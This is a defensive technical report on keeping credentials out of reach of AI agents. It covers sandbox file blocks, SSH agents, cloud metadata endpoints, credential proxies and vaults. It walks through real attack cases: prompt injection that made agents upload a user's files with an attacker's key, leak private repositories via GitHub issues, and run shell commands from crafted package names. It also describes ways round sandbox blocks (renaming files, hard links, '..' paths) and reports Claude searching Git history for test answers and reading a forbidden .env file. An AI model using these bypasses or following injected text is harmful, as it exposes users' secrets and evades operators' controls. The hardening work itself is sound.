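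*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends passing such keys through a pipe or in memory, never through a readable file. The paper catalogues 30 design decisions that Joshi drew from building a desktop harness called Crewroom and testing ten others.

A filtered variable can also return if the harness runs commands through a login shell that can read the user's startup files. A login shell reads those files when it opens, and many developers set a token in them. OpenAI lists turning off login shells as an optional way to harden Codex.

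### Login files in the home directory

Command-line tools save logins in predictable places, usually in files and folders whose names begin with a dot, such as the AWS credentials file, the folder of SSH keys for remote logins, and the settings files of package managers. A container or virtual machine that starts with an empty filesystem has none of these, while a sandbox that starts with the user's whole disk has to block them one by one.

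Claude Code's built-in sandbox is of the second kind, and Anthropic supplies no default list of credential files to block. The user can list files that sandboxed commands may not read and variables that the harness should unset before running them. A project's settings can add to this list but can't remove the user's entries, so a hostile repository can't use its settings to unblock a file. Like the rest of the sandbox, the list covers only shell commands, so hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at certain events) and local tool servers still run with the user's full access. If the user turns off the sandbox's file restrictions, the listed files are no longer blocked, but the harness still unsets the listed variables.

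Blocking a path is weaker than removing the file, because the block applies to a location and the contents can move. Joshi describes a command that renames a login file into a writable cache folder and then reads it there. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, can also get around the block if it already exists. Joshi therefore wants a sandbox to forbid reading each blocked path, and also creating, renaming or removing the path or its parent folders. A rule for one filename will also miss a backup copy with ".bak" added to its name.

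### SSH agents and keychains

Some credentials are available through a service, so hiding files doesn't block access to them. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a background program that keeps private keys in memory and uses them to sign login requests. Other programs contact it through a Unix socket, whose location is stored in an environment variable. An injected command can't copy a key through the socket, but as long as it can reach the socket, it can log in to any server that accepts the key.

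The sandbox has to block connections to the socket, because code can find it in its usual folder even after the variable is unset. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Unix sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter, whereas Codex's network proxy permits only the sockets the user lists. Ordinary SSH can't leave Claude Code's sandbox, because SSH ignores the proxy. But Anthropic notes that permitting a hostname allows connections to every port on it unless the user specifies one, so a program that tunnelled SSH through the proxy to GitHub might still be able to use the developer's key.

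A keychain is the operating system's encrypted store for passwords and tokens. The encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but does much less against a program running as the logged-in user, which may be able to request a secret directly or run an authorised tool that prints it. In the original version of Cowork, Anthropic kept credentials in the host's keychain and ran the agent in a virtual machine that could not reach it. An operating-system sandbox has to block the keychain service explicitly. On Linux desktops, that service usually communicates over D-Bus, which is one reason to keep D-Bus out of the sandbox.

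### Secrets inside the project

The agent must be able to read the project folder, so any secrets in it must be handled separately. One common leftover is a token in a Git remote, the saved address of the server a repository synchronises with. Scripts often clone private repositories using an address that includes a token, and Git stores the full address in the project's configuration file. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing this file but lets them read it. The developer can replace the address with one that has no token, and should also check any other remotes and nested repositories.

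Git history can also contain credentials, because deleting a key from the current files leaves it in older commits. An agent may search those commits even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models look through Git history for the answers to a coding test. The developer should revoke any key that was ever committed, or give the agent a copy of the project without its history.

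Many applications also take their settings from environment variables, which developers store for local use in a file called .env. Telling the agent not to open this file doesn't reliably stop it. The blog post *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a case in which Claude read the file even though the developer's instruction file specifically told it not to, and the contents went to the model provider's servers. Mounting the folder read-only doesn't help either, because a thief only needs to read the file, not change it. Anthropic suggests leaving such files out of the mount or copying in only the source files that the task needs.

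### Hiding secrets by place or by name

Leaving those files out can disrupt the agent's task, and how much depends on the kind of secret they hold. Joshi distinguishes secrets that a harness can identify by location from those it can identify only by name. SSH keys, cloud logins and publishing tokens are normally in fixed locations outside any project, and few tasks need them. Secrets identified by name, such as .env files and files named after keys, are also ordinary project files. If the harness hides them, the application may not start and its tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

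Hiding both kinds everywhere gives the strongest protection but breaks the most projects. Joshi compromises by hiding the fixed login locations in every mode, with no way to reopen them, and applying name rules only where they don't disrupt work that already runs. The agent can then still read a project's own secret files while working in that project, so an injected instruction could expose them. The harness could instead block access or prompt the user each time, but this would stop some ordinary work.

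Smaller mistakes in these rules also cause problems. An agent started in a subfolder may be unable to read the .env file at the top of the repository. Hiding Git's global configuration file makes every Git command fail. Joshi suggests two alternatives for tools like Git that read their configuration on every call: hiding only the part that contains the credential, or leaving the file readable and blocking changes to it.

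Developers can often avoid the choice by filling the .env file with dummy values or passwords that work only on a local test database. The tests still run, and the agent has nothing valuable to steal. When a test has to contact a real service, the file can hold a placeholder that a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real credential.

Joshi's test for these rules covers both leaks and breakage. The tester plants a harmless fake variable for each secret-like name and checks that none reaches a command. The tester also tries to open hidden files through every tool, then runs the project's tests and other routine tasks to see what no longer works. In Claude Code, the model has to run these checks, because commands the user types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

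Joshi says Crewroom does not yet hide the fixed login places from every tool in every mode. The paper is therefore useful as a list of things to check, but it can't show how often other harnesses leak credentials.

### Cloud metadata endpoints

An agent on a rented cloud server may inherit authority without any stored key. The provider gives the machine an identity, which AWS calls a role, and a metadata service at a fixed local address issues temporary credentials for it. Programs on the machine can usually get these credentials by requesting them, so deleting credential files and unsetting environment variables does not remove this access.

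BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that four services in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents, run in Firecracker virtual machines. Each machine can have a role, and any code that gets into the machine can read the role's temporary credentials from the metadata address. The virtual machine isolates the code from other customers and from the host, but not from the credentials.

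In September 2026, BeyondTrust published an attack that used this arrangement. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a function for installing Python packages accepted crafted package names, which then ran as shell commands in AgentCore's code-execution sandbox. From inside the sandbox, the researchers read the role's credentials without breaking Firecracker's isolation. The attack required a vulnerable version of Amazon's development kit, a code-execution sandbox with a role attached, and a package name that an attacker could influence. The name could come from a web page the agent had processed or from the dependency files of an untrusted repository.

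The researchers found a way around Amazon's first fix. AWS (2026) recommends version 1.18.1 or later, and tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated text to the function. The upgrade closes this route, but the service is designed to run model-written code, so an ordinary prompt injection could still direct the model to write code that requests the same credentials.

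According to BeyondTrust, customers can create AgentCore's code-execution and browser services without attaching a role, which leaves the machine with no credentials to leak. The two services that run the agent itself require a role, so their operators can only limit what the role permits.

Where a role has to stay, the operator can try to block the metadata address. Claude Code's proxy refuses a hostname that resolves only to this address, but Anthropic says the check doesn't apply when the proxy forwards traffic through a corporate proxy or when a request uses the numeric address. The allowlist and the permission mode govern numeric requests instead. In the mode that skips permission prompts, unlisted destinations are open unless the user has also locked the allowlist. On a cloud server, a firewall rule that blocks the address is safer.

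### Browser sessions

A browser agent that works in the user's everyday browser inherits every account the user is logged in to. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, usually a bearer token, which the browser attaches to later requests to that site. If injected text makes the agent open the user's webmail and forward a message, the browser supplies the login automatically, without the agent having to see the cookie. Hiding the cookie file stops a shell command from copying the session, but the agent can still use the session through the browser.

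The usual remedy is a separate browser profile with an empty cookie store. Some products offer this as a logged-out mode. OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, launched in October 2025 with an optional mode in which the agent did not use the user's existing cookies.

A new browser profile may still inherit some access. If the user turns on synchronisation, it can copy saved passwords from the old profile, and a password manager extension can fill them in. On a work computer, single sign-on may log the browser in without a prompt. Some internal websites require no login from anyone on the company network. An operator can check for such access by opening a few important sites in the new profile and seeing whether any recognises the user.

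A clean profile also stops being clean once somebody logs in. If the user signs in to a shop halfway through a task, an injection in any page the agent reads afterwards could use the shop account. Text the agent read before the login is still in its context, and the model could act on that too. It is safer to do the research in one logged-out session and the purchase in another, which starts without the pages from the first.

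Logged-out browsing doesn't work for tasks that need an account, such as sorting an inbox. But the agent can read the bug report just as well while logged out, because the issue is public.

### Why removal has to come first

Suppose the developer starts the agent with all five credentials in place, has it read the issue, and only then deletes the AWS file. An injected command may already have printed the keys, which would put them in the conversation sent to the model provider. Deleting the file doesn't remove that copy. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also writes session transcripts to disk by default, and other copies may exist in build logs, caches or a file that the injected command saved for later.

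Programs that are already running have copies too. A process keeps the environment it started with, so a background build server may still hold a token long after the harness has removed it from its own environment. A program that opened a credential file before it was deleted can usually keep reading it. Once a secret has been exposed to an agent that reads untrusted text, the only reliable way to make the copies harmless is to revoke the secret at the service that issued it.

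The safest time to remove credentials is before the harness starts, because untrusted text can arrive before the user types anything. Many harnesses load a project's settings and instruction files at launch, along with notes saved by earlier sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in such notes, in an instruction file or in the state of a scheduled agent will load again every time the agent starts. If an agent runs without credentials at first but receives some for a second session, that session may load instructions injected during the first. Before starting the second session, the operator should therefore discard or review anything the agent wrote after reading untrusted text.

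### Project settings that ran before consent

The three Claude Code flaws mentioned earlier let a project's settings take effect before the user had trusted the folder, so an attack could begin that early. In Anthropic's clearest example, an attacker commits a hook to a repository, and the hook runs as soon as somebody starts Claude Code there, even if they only want to look at a proposed change. The model played no part in this, so training it to resist injection would not have prevented the attack. A hook runs with the user's full access, so it could use any credentials the user's account could reach.

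Anthropic now delays that work until the user consents. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

Joshi states a testable rule that nothing a folder's files declare may run or grant rights before the user trusts the folder. Crewroom passed this test, but consent given once can cover things the user never saw. A harness may fingerprint the approved hook settings and ask again if they change, but if the fingerprint omits the script that a hook runs, an attacker can alter the script without triggering a new prompt. A maintainer might also trust their own repository and later check out a stranger's branch in the same folder. Consent prompts do not help in either situation, but starting the harness without credentials leaves fewer for an attacker to steal.

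### Setup with secrets, work without them

Some tasks need a credential at the start and not afterwards, for example to download private packages. Codex's cloud version handles this by dividing each task into two phases:

1. OpenAI prepares a container with the project's code and runs the user's setup scripts. These scripts have internet access and can use the secrets that the user has configured.
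2. Codex removes the secrets, and the agent starts work. It has no internet access unless the user has enabled it.

When the agent finishes, it shows its changes to the user, who decides whether to open a pull request. The agent can run the tests against private packages without ever holding the token used to download them.

The protection works only if the user enters the registry token as a secret. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes secrets from ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task. The agent can access a token entered as an ordinary variable until the task ends.

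Removing the secrets also leaves behind any copies the setup scripts made. The scripts run in their own shell session, so a variable they export disappears when the session ends. But a package manager may save its login in a settings file, and cloning a repository may save a token in the Git remote. OpenAI tells users to put variables they want to keep in the shell's startup file, where a secret would persist too. Before it finishes, a setup script can delete any login files it created and then search the container for the secret's value.

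A credential left in the container can affect more than one task. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours to make later tasks faster. In business accounts, all users of an environment share that copy, so an agent working for one person could reach a token left over from another person's setup. Codex discards the copy when someone changes the scripts, variables or secrets, and users can also reset it by hand.

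The two-phase design protects secrets from text that the model reads later, but a malicious package can steal them during setup, before the model has read anything. Installing a package can run its author's code, which during setup may have access to both the secrets and the internet. When Codex reuses a saved container, it switches to the task's branch and then runs an optional maintenance script, which often updates dependencies. If a stranger wrote the branch, they may also have chosen the packages. Pinning dependencies to reviewed versions reduces the risk of theft, as does using a setup token that can only download.

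Keeping the agent offline limits the damage from any credentials that setup leaves behind, since a command that finds a forgotten token has no direct way to send it out. The token can still leak if the agent's proposed changes include it and the user publishes them without noticing.

### The five credentials before and after

After the sandboxing step, the developer's agent runs in a sandbox that hides most of the home directory and permits three network destinations. The agent still has the environment of the terminal that launched it, the repository's saved settings and its own settings folder. This example assumes the five credentials are in typical places. The developer writes a short launch script that starts the harness with an empty environment and adds back only what the task requires.

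| Credential | Where the laptop keeps it | What changes before launch | Within the agent's reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Environment variable | The script passes it to the harness through a pipe, and commands start without it | Yes, in the harness's memory |
| GitHub token | Environment variable, and the repository's Git remote | The developer removes it from the remote, and the script passes it on deliberately | Yes |
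| Private registry token | Package manager's settings file in the home directory | The file stays outside the sandbox, since this library uses only public packages | No |
| AWS keys | Credentials file in the home directory | The file stays outside the sandbox, and the script passes on no AWS variables | No |
| Publishing token | Environment variable | The script leaves it out | No |

The script also gives the agent a new, empty settings folder. The old one contained transcripts of earlier sessions, which could still include a key that a command had printed. In the repository, the developer replaces the real values in the .env file with dummy ones and revokes an old key that turned up in the Git history. The SSH agent's socket and the keychain service are outside the sandbox.

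If the agent now follows the hidden comment, it won't find the AWS file or be able to reach any other copy of the keys. It also can't release a poisoned version of the library, because the public registry requires the publishing token. But it can still use the GitHub token to change every repository the developer owns, and code in the sandbox might still extract the model API key from the harness. The developer can't simply leave out these two credentials, because the task depends on both.

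## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

The bug fix still requires the model API key and the GitHub token, but a credential proxy can hold both for the agent outside the sandbox. An injected command then can't copy them, although it may still be able to use them.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the agent is ready to open its pull request and contacts api.github.com, the address where GitHub accepts requests from programs. The designs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker describe differ in detail, but the request takes roughly this route:

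1. A command in the sandbox reads the variable that normally contains the GitHub token. It finds a meaningless placeholder and puts that in the request. In some designs, the command sends no credential at all.
2. The sandbox has no other way out to the network, so the request goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks whether this credential may go to this host. A stricter proxy also checks what the request would do.
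4. If the request passes, the proxy fetches the real token from a store outside the sandbox and writes it into the request.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it to GitHub.
6. GitHub's response returns through the proxy to the agent.

OpenAI gives a simple way to see this in its own version. A command in the sandbox uses the variable to request the user's account details from GitHub, and the request succeeds, but printing the variable shows only the placeholder.

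A simpler method works for the model API key. The operator can configure Claude Code to send its model requests to a proxy's address. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then sends these requests unencrypted, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them to the real service. The proxy doesn't have to decrypt traffic, but this method covers only calls to the model.

A proxy also gathers scattered keys in one place. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a fleet of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file. Maiti's design moves the keys into a separate container beside each agent, which acts as the proxy and limits the number, destination and size of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't read the keys. However, the design protects only the credentials the proxy holds.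 The network rules for the fleet's security-audit agents allow connections to Google's cloud metadata address, and code that can contact that address may be able to get other credentials there.

### Four ways to add the secret

| Method | What happens outside the sandbox | What the operator has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Custom tool | A separate service makes the authenticated call itself | A tool for each service the agent needs |
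| Decrypting proxy | The proxy writes the secret into the request | A certificate that programs in the sandbox trust, and a route for programs that ignore proxy settings |
| Placeholder | The proxy swaps a dummy value for the secret | The same, plus a list of the hosts and headers where the swap may happen |
| Session token | The proxy checks a token that only it accepts, then attaches the real one | A proxy that can interpret the service's requests |

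With a custom tool, the agent never composes the authenticated request. Anthropic's example is a Git tool that takes commands from the agent and passes them to a service on the host, which logs in to the remote repository. Nobody has to decrypt traffic, and the agent can do only what the tool offers. But existing command-line programs can't use the tool, so somebody has to write a replacement for each one.

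How much a custom tool restricts an agent also depends on which arguments the model can fill in. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) advise that an agent handling one customer's support request get a tool fixed to that customer's data, because injected text could change a customer number that the model fills in. Likewise, a tool for opening the developer's pull request should have the library's name built in.

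A decrypting proxy works with ordinary programs, provided they trust its certificate and send their traffic to it. Anthropic says that most common tools, including curl, pip, npm and Git, follow the standard proxy settings. The built-in fetch function in Node.js ignores them by default, but recent versions have a switch that makes it follow them. For programs that can't be configured to use a proxy, the operator can redirect outgoing connections at the network level to a transparent proxy. The redirected traffic is still encrypted, so these programs must also trust the proxy's certificate.

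Placeholders exist because many programs won't start without a key, and some check the key's format. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes two approaches. For well-known services, Docker's proxy overwrites the login header on encrypted requests, whatever the sandbox put there. For other services, an experimental feature generates a unique placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key wherever it appears in the headers the user chose.

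A proxy that swaps a placeholder for the real credential fails if a program changes the placeholder before sending it. Git, for example, normally encodes the username and token together, so a proxy that searches for the exact placeholder won't find it. A proxy that overwrites the whole header avoids this problem.

Docker's restriction to chosen headers also helps prevent token leaks. If the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request, an attacker could inject text that makes the agent post the placeholder as a comment on a public issue, and the proxy would replace it with the real token. Anthropic lets operators of its hosted agents allow the swap in headers, the body or both. Allowing it in the body is risky on any service where the agent can write text that others can read.

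Placeholders also can't replace a secret that a program has to compute with. The AWS keys, for example, are used to sign requests, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises keeping such credentials in the operator's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation.

An SSH agent lets programs use SSH keys without reading them. Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into its sandboxes by default, although configurations in its newest format have to enable this explicitly. Code in the sandbox can then log in with the developer's keys wherever the network rules permit.

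A session token is a real credential that works only with the proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code uses one. Git runs in the sandbox and logs in to a proxy with a credential made for this purpose. The proxy verifies that credential and the contents of the request, including whether the agent is pushing to the configured branch, before it attaches the real GitHub token.

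An attacker who copies a session token gets little from it, but the token can still reveal information. Pluto Security examined Anthropic's hosted agents and found that any process in the sandbox could read the token for the outgoing proxy. That token contained details of the customer's organisation, session identifiers and the full list of permitted hosts. Pluto Security also reports that unsetting the proxy variables did not bypass the proxy.

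### Vaults in hosted services and on the laptop

Companies that run agents for their customers now offer vaults, which store credentials apart from the agent's instructions and settings. In OpenAI's Agents API, the operator saves a token in a vault and attaches the vault to a session. Retrieving the credential returns its description but never the secret. For code that runs in a sandbox, the operator also names an environment variable, which holds a placeholder inside the sandbox. This works only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts.

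Two lists control where the token can go. The first contains the hosts that the sandbox may contact, and the second contains the hosts for which the proxy will supply the token. A developer can easily set the second and forget the first, because OpenAI leaves outgoing network access fully open by default. Injected code then can't send the GitHub token to an attacker, but it can send everything else in the sandbox, including the values of ordinary environment variables.

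Anthropic's hosted agents work similarly. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the service attaches the real key at the edge of the network, and only for domains the operator has allowed. But the API also has an "unrestricted" setting, in which the proxy substitutes the real key in requests to any host the sandbox may contact. Anthropic notes that the sandbox's network policy is then the only boundary. If that policy is also open, an injected command could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key on the way, so the attacker would get the key despite the vault.

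When an operator replaces a leaked key, running sessions on Anthropic's service use the new value from their next call, while an existing sandbox on OpenAI's keeps the old value until the operator starts a new session. Deleting a credential from an OpenAI vault does not stop a running session or revoke the credential at the service that issued it.

Docker's local sandboxes would suit the developer with the bug report, because they run on a laptop. Docker stores the secrets in the operating system's keychain. On Linux machines without one, it stores them in an ordinary file, and any process that can read the file can take them. Docker can also run a helper program on the host to fetch a secret when the proxy needs it. It advises keeping the helper out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could alter the helper, and the host would run the altered version with the developer's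 full access.

A secret can also enter the sandbox through a service's response. For example, an error message might repeat the request's headers, including the token the proxy just added. For its custom secrets, Docker's proxy searches each response for the secret, in plain form and in three common encodings, and masks what it finds. Docker says this can't catch everything. The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous connections, and it may miss a secret split across several fields.

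### The Corvic experiment

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether code in a sandbox could find or divert a credential supplied by Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. The agent's code receives only the name of a connector, a stored link to an outside service, and the vault adds the credential to requests sent to that service's address.

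The researchers ran two tests on 27 September 2026 and wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

The first test used a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and searched the sandbox for secrets. It checked the names and values of 20 environment variables, the file that records the process's starting environment, 12 common credential locations and the folders where containers often keep secrets. It also requested credentials from the Amazon and Google metadata addresses. To see whether a credential would be sent to the wrong service, the test contacted unrelated services, including three echo services, which send back whatever they receive.

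The second test used a GitHub connector to check where the credential went. A request for the account's details had to succeed without the code supplying a token. The code also inspected its own request headers, scanned the environment for token patterns, and sent requests to two echo services and to OpenAI's list of models, which requires a login. If the vault had attached the GitHub token to every request, the echo services would have returned it.

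All 16 scored probes gave the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded, the searches found no secrets, the metadata requests timed out, the echo services showed no credential, and OpenAI rejected the request sent to it for lack of a login.

The request to FRED failed for a different reason. FRED expects its key in the web address, but somebody had configured the connector to send it in a header, so FRED replied that the key was missing. The failure exposed nothing, and the researchers scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they were secure, but it does weaken the first test somewhat. The second test relies on the successful GitHub request to show that the vault adds credentials at all, because an echo service would also receive no credential if the vault never added one.

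The experiment supports only the claim that ordinary code could not find the credential in the usual places or divert it to a few other sites. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapted to the product, a model given injected instructions, or redirects from an approved site to another. They describe the work as a small functional check, not a certification.

They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The ratings are the authors' expert judgements, not measurements.

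| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |

The large reductions are all for threats in which someone obtains the secret. The score for an over-privileged connector, whose token permits more than the task requires, fell only from 20 to 15. That was the smallest proportional drop of the eight and left the highest remaining score. Kenney and colleagues explain that a token with write permission keeps that permission wherever it is stored. Moving a GitHub token with write access to every repository into a vault protects the token, but the agent can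 still change all of those repositories.

### Stealing a credential and misusing it

Someone who steals a bearer token can use it from any computer, without going through the proxy, until it expires or somebody revokes it. The developer is better off if an attacker can only misuse the token through the proxy, because that works only while the agent is running, and the developer can stop it by ending the session. The requests also have to satisfy the proxy's rules, and they appear in its log.

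But one request can be enough to do damage. A proxy that checks only the hostname would add the token to a malicious push to another of the developer's repositories. If the GitHub token has permission to manage the account's keys, a single request could also register the attacker's SSH key, which would still work after the session ended and the developer replaced the token.

Ubl and Arora, writing for the cloud company Vercel, also distinguish between copying secrets out and misusing them while the system runs. They add that a harness and the code its model writes shouldn't share a sandbox, because the code may be able to steal the harness's credentials or use any that the proxy adds for the harness. Vercel recommends running generated code in its own temporary virtual machine, with a proxy that supplies only the credentials the code needs. Vercel sells both parts of this arrangement, but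 the reasoning applies to any provider. In the bug fix, the tests don't need to call the model, so a proxy could leave the model API key out of requests from the machine that runs them.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* applies the same idea to the one key that has to be in the sandbox. A program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service needs this key, and code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI therefore limits the key to connecting environments.

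### The files that left through an approved domain

A proxy that guards the user's credentials may fail to catch credentials that the attacker supplies. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated such an attack. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had earlier reported the same weakness in the claude.ai chat service. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the report but not fixed the problem.

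Cowork ran in a virtual machine, and a proxy let its outgoing traffic reach only approved domains. One of these was api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs to call Anthropic's models. The same domain also hosts a file storage service. The attacker supplied a document that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

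None of the defences described so far would have stopped this. The attack did not break out of the virtual machine, the user's credentials stayed on the host, and the traffic went to a company the user already trusted with the same files. Training models to resist injection did not guarantee protection either. PromptArmor's main demonstration used the smaller Claude Haiku, but a similar attack also worked on Opus 4.5, then among the models most resistant to injection.

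Anthropic's engineers now describe each entry in their allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function that anyone can reach through it. They concluded that they had been wrong to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Such a grant is far broader than a capability in Hardy's sense, which covers one operation on one resource. The entry for api.anthropic.com was meant to let the agent call a model, but it also let the agent upload files to any Anthropic account.

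Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the company's API. Anthropic gives each virtual machine its own session token, and the new proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. Injected text could still get the agent to use the session token to upload a file, but the file would go to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. The proxy also blocks headers that would cause Anthropic's servers to fetch data from elsewhere.

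Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine has the information about which token belongs to the session. However, code that took complete control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy inside it, whereas it could not reach a proxy on the host.

When Vercel's proxy adds a header to a request, it overwrites any header of the same name that the sandbox has set, so a request with an attacker's key would leave with the operator's key instead. This works only if the proxy covers every header in which the service accepts a credential, and does so on every request. Docker's proxy, for example, doesn't remove credentials that a program attaches to unencrypted requests.

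### Checking the method, the path and the account

The Cowork attack worked because one hostname serves all of Anthropic's customers. GitHub likewise serves the developer's library, the developer's private projects and an attacker's repositories through api.github.com, so a rule that names only the host can't distinguish between them. Docker's built-in GitHub setting is broader still because it adds the developer's token to requests for six hostnames, including the one for gists, which are text snippets that users can share publicly.

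A proxy that decrypts requests can apply narrower rules. The method indicates the type of operation, such as GET for reading, POST for creating and DELETE for removing. The path, the part of the address after the hostname, usually identifies the repository, and the credential identifies the account. A rule could allow the GitHub token only on GET and POST requests whose paths begin with the library's name. The agent could then read the issue and open the pull request, but it could not delete the repository, change another one or create a gist.

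Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, built a proxy with such rules and attacked it. In one group of ten attacks:

- four sent the GitHub token to permitted sites that had no right to receive it;
- four used the right site for a forbidden operation, such as creating a gist or deleting an issue;
- two put a different secret into an otherwise permitted request.

The proxy blocked all ten, and all ten succeeded when Zhao switched these checks off. A proxy that tied the token to a hostname would have stopped only the first four.

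Two of the forbidden requests had paths that disguised their destination. The paths began with the permitted project's name, then used "..", which means "go up one level", to reach the gist service. A proxy that checks only the beginning of the path would approve them. Zhao's proxy works out where the path leads before applying the rule, just as a harness has to resolve symbolic links before it checks a file's location.

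Zhao wrote both the defence and the attacks, and designed each group of attacks to exercise a particular component. Zhao acknowledges that the results show the checks work as specified but don't rule out ways around them. The experiment also disabled the host, path and content checks together, so it doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

How precisely a rule about methods and paths can limit an agent depends on how the service arranges its addresses. GitHub also has a GraphQL interface, where every query and every change is a POST request to the same path, with the details in the body, so a path rule can only permit or forbid all of it. Similarly, the path of a Git push identifies the repository but not the branch, so a path rule can't limit pushes to one branch. The Git proxy for Claude Code on the web can do this because it interprets the contents of the push. Interpreting contents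 takes more work than listing paths, and somebody has to do it again for each service.

Even a perfect rule about which operations an agent may perform doesn't control what the agent sends in them. If the agent may create an issue or a pull request, injected text can make it paste confidential material there. Zhao's proxy searches outgoing requests for private keys, common types of token and the secrets it holds. But it can't recognise ordinary source code as confidential, and it may miss a secret that the agent has encoded.

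### The bug fix behind a proxy

The developer now moves the GitHub token and the model API key into a proxy on the laptop, outside the sandbox. The sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate and contains only placeholders for them. The developer also writes GitHub rules that allow the agent to read the library and its issues, push to one new branch and open a pull request. The proxy removes any other login from requests.

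| Request from the sandbox | Rule on the hostname alone | Rules on method, path, branch and account |
|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request on the library | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push a change to another repository | Allowed | Refused |
| Upload files to the attacker's repository with the attacker's token | Allowed | Refused |
| Paste confidential text into the pull request | Allowed | Allowed, unless a scanner recognises it |

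The hidden comment can no longer be used to steal any of the five credentials. Injected code can still call the model at the developer's expense while the session lasts, so a spending limit on the model key is worthwhile. The code can also misuse the pull request, which is public as soon as the agent opens it.

The developer's other repositories are safe only as long as the proxy filters requests correctly. GitHub still accepts the token for all of them, so one overly broad path rule or one incorrectly parsed request would expose them all again. A token that GitHub accepted only for this library would protect the others even if the proxy failed.

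## Which credentials must remain, and how narrow they can be

Before relying on a proxy, an operator should decide which credentials the task needs at all and how little each of them can permit.

### A broad token that nobody stole

The GitHub attack that Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta shows how much damage a broad token allows even when it stays secret. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack. A user had a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, and had linked the Claude Desktop app to GitHub through GitHub's official connector. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The researchers filed a malicious issue in the game's repository, and the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

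The agent read the issue, followed the instructions in it to fetch data from the private repositories, and put what it found in a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

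The agent could read the private repositories because, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the connector works on the user's account. The connector's code had no flaw, and the attacker never obtained the token. A proxy that checked only the hostname would have forwarded every request. If the token had been valid only for the game's repository, GitHub would have refused the requests for private data.

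Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks calls to any repository other than the first one the agent uses in a session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules. The rule lets someone who works on many repositories use one token instead of creating one for each. But a mistake in the rule would expose all of those repositories, while a narrow token would still limit the agent's access if the rule failed.

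GitHub (2025) later added credential scanning to its connector's tool calls on public repositories. This could catch AWS keys in a pull request but not a salary or a project name, because those don't look like credentials.

### Sorting credentials by what the task needs

An operator can withhold a credential, let the agent use it through a proxy, narrow what it permits, or make it expire soon. The last three work well together. Withholding is best whenever the task can succeed without the credential, because then no other control has to work correctly. For credentials the task does need, the choice depends on what the agent uses them for.

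An agent can't run without its model, so the proxy has to supply a model key. A request to a model may contain anything, so the operator can't narrow the key to one task, but can often limit it to one type of use. OpenAI, for example, has separate permissions for running the model, managing agent sessions and managing the vaults that store other credentials. Giving each agent its own key also lets the operator set a spending limit and cancel one key without disrupting the other agents.

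Reading a public repository requires no credential. For a private one, the agent needs a read-only token limited to that repository. Downloading public packages usually requires no credential either. For private packages, a setup script can use a download-only token and discard it before the agent starts.

Writing results is harder to restrict, because an attacker can misuse the same permission the agent needs. An agent that can push a bug fix can also push malicious code. The operator can still limit where the agent writes, ideally to a place where a person reviews the result before anyone relies on it.

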